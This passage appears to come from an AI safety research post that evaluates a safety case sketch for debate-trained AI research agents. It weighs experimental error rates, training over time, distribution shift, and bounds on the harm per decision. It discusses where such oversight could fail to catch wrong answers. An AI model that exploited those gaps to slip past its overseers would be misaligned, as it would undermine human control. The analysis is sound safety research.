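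The error rates are also far higher than the sketch allows. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, and the best debate-trained Alice still got about a quarter of the held-back problems wrong. Most of those errors probably reflect the difficulty of the mathematics, since an Alice trained on the true answers made almost as many. A safety case would need easier questions, a more capable model, or a way for the agent to admit that it doesn't know.

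Alice's accuracy held up over many training steps, which helps the case for claim 3 because the sketch depends on training the agent for as long as it is in use. However, Kenton and colleagues drew their training and test problems at random from the same collection, whereas an agent doing research would keep meeting new kinds of questions.

None of these experiments bears on claim 4, which is about the setting rather than the debate. If one bad decision can do at most ρ harm, and the agent makes k decisions before the next round of training, ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. Whether it is depends on the data center's security and on what the company does with the papers. The research tasks in the sketch would take a person 5 to 15 days and have no answer key, so developers couldn't measure the error rate the way Kenton and colleagues did.
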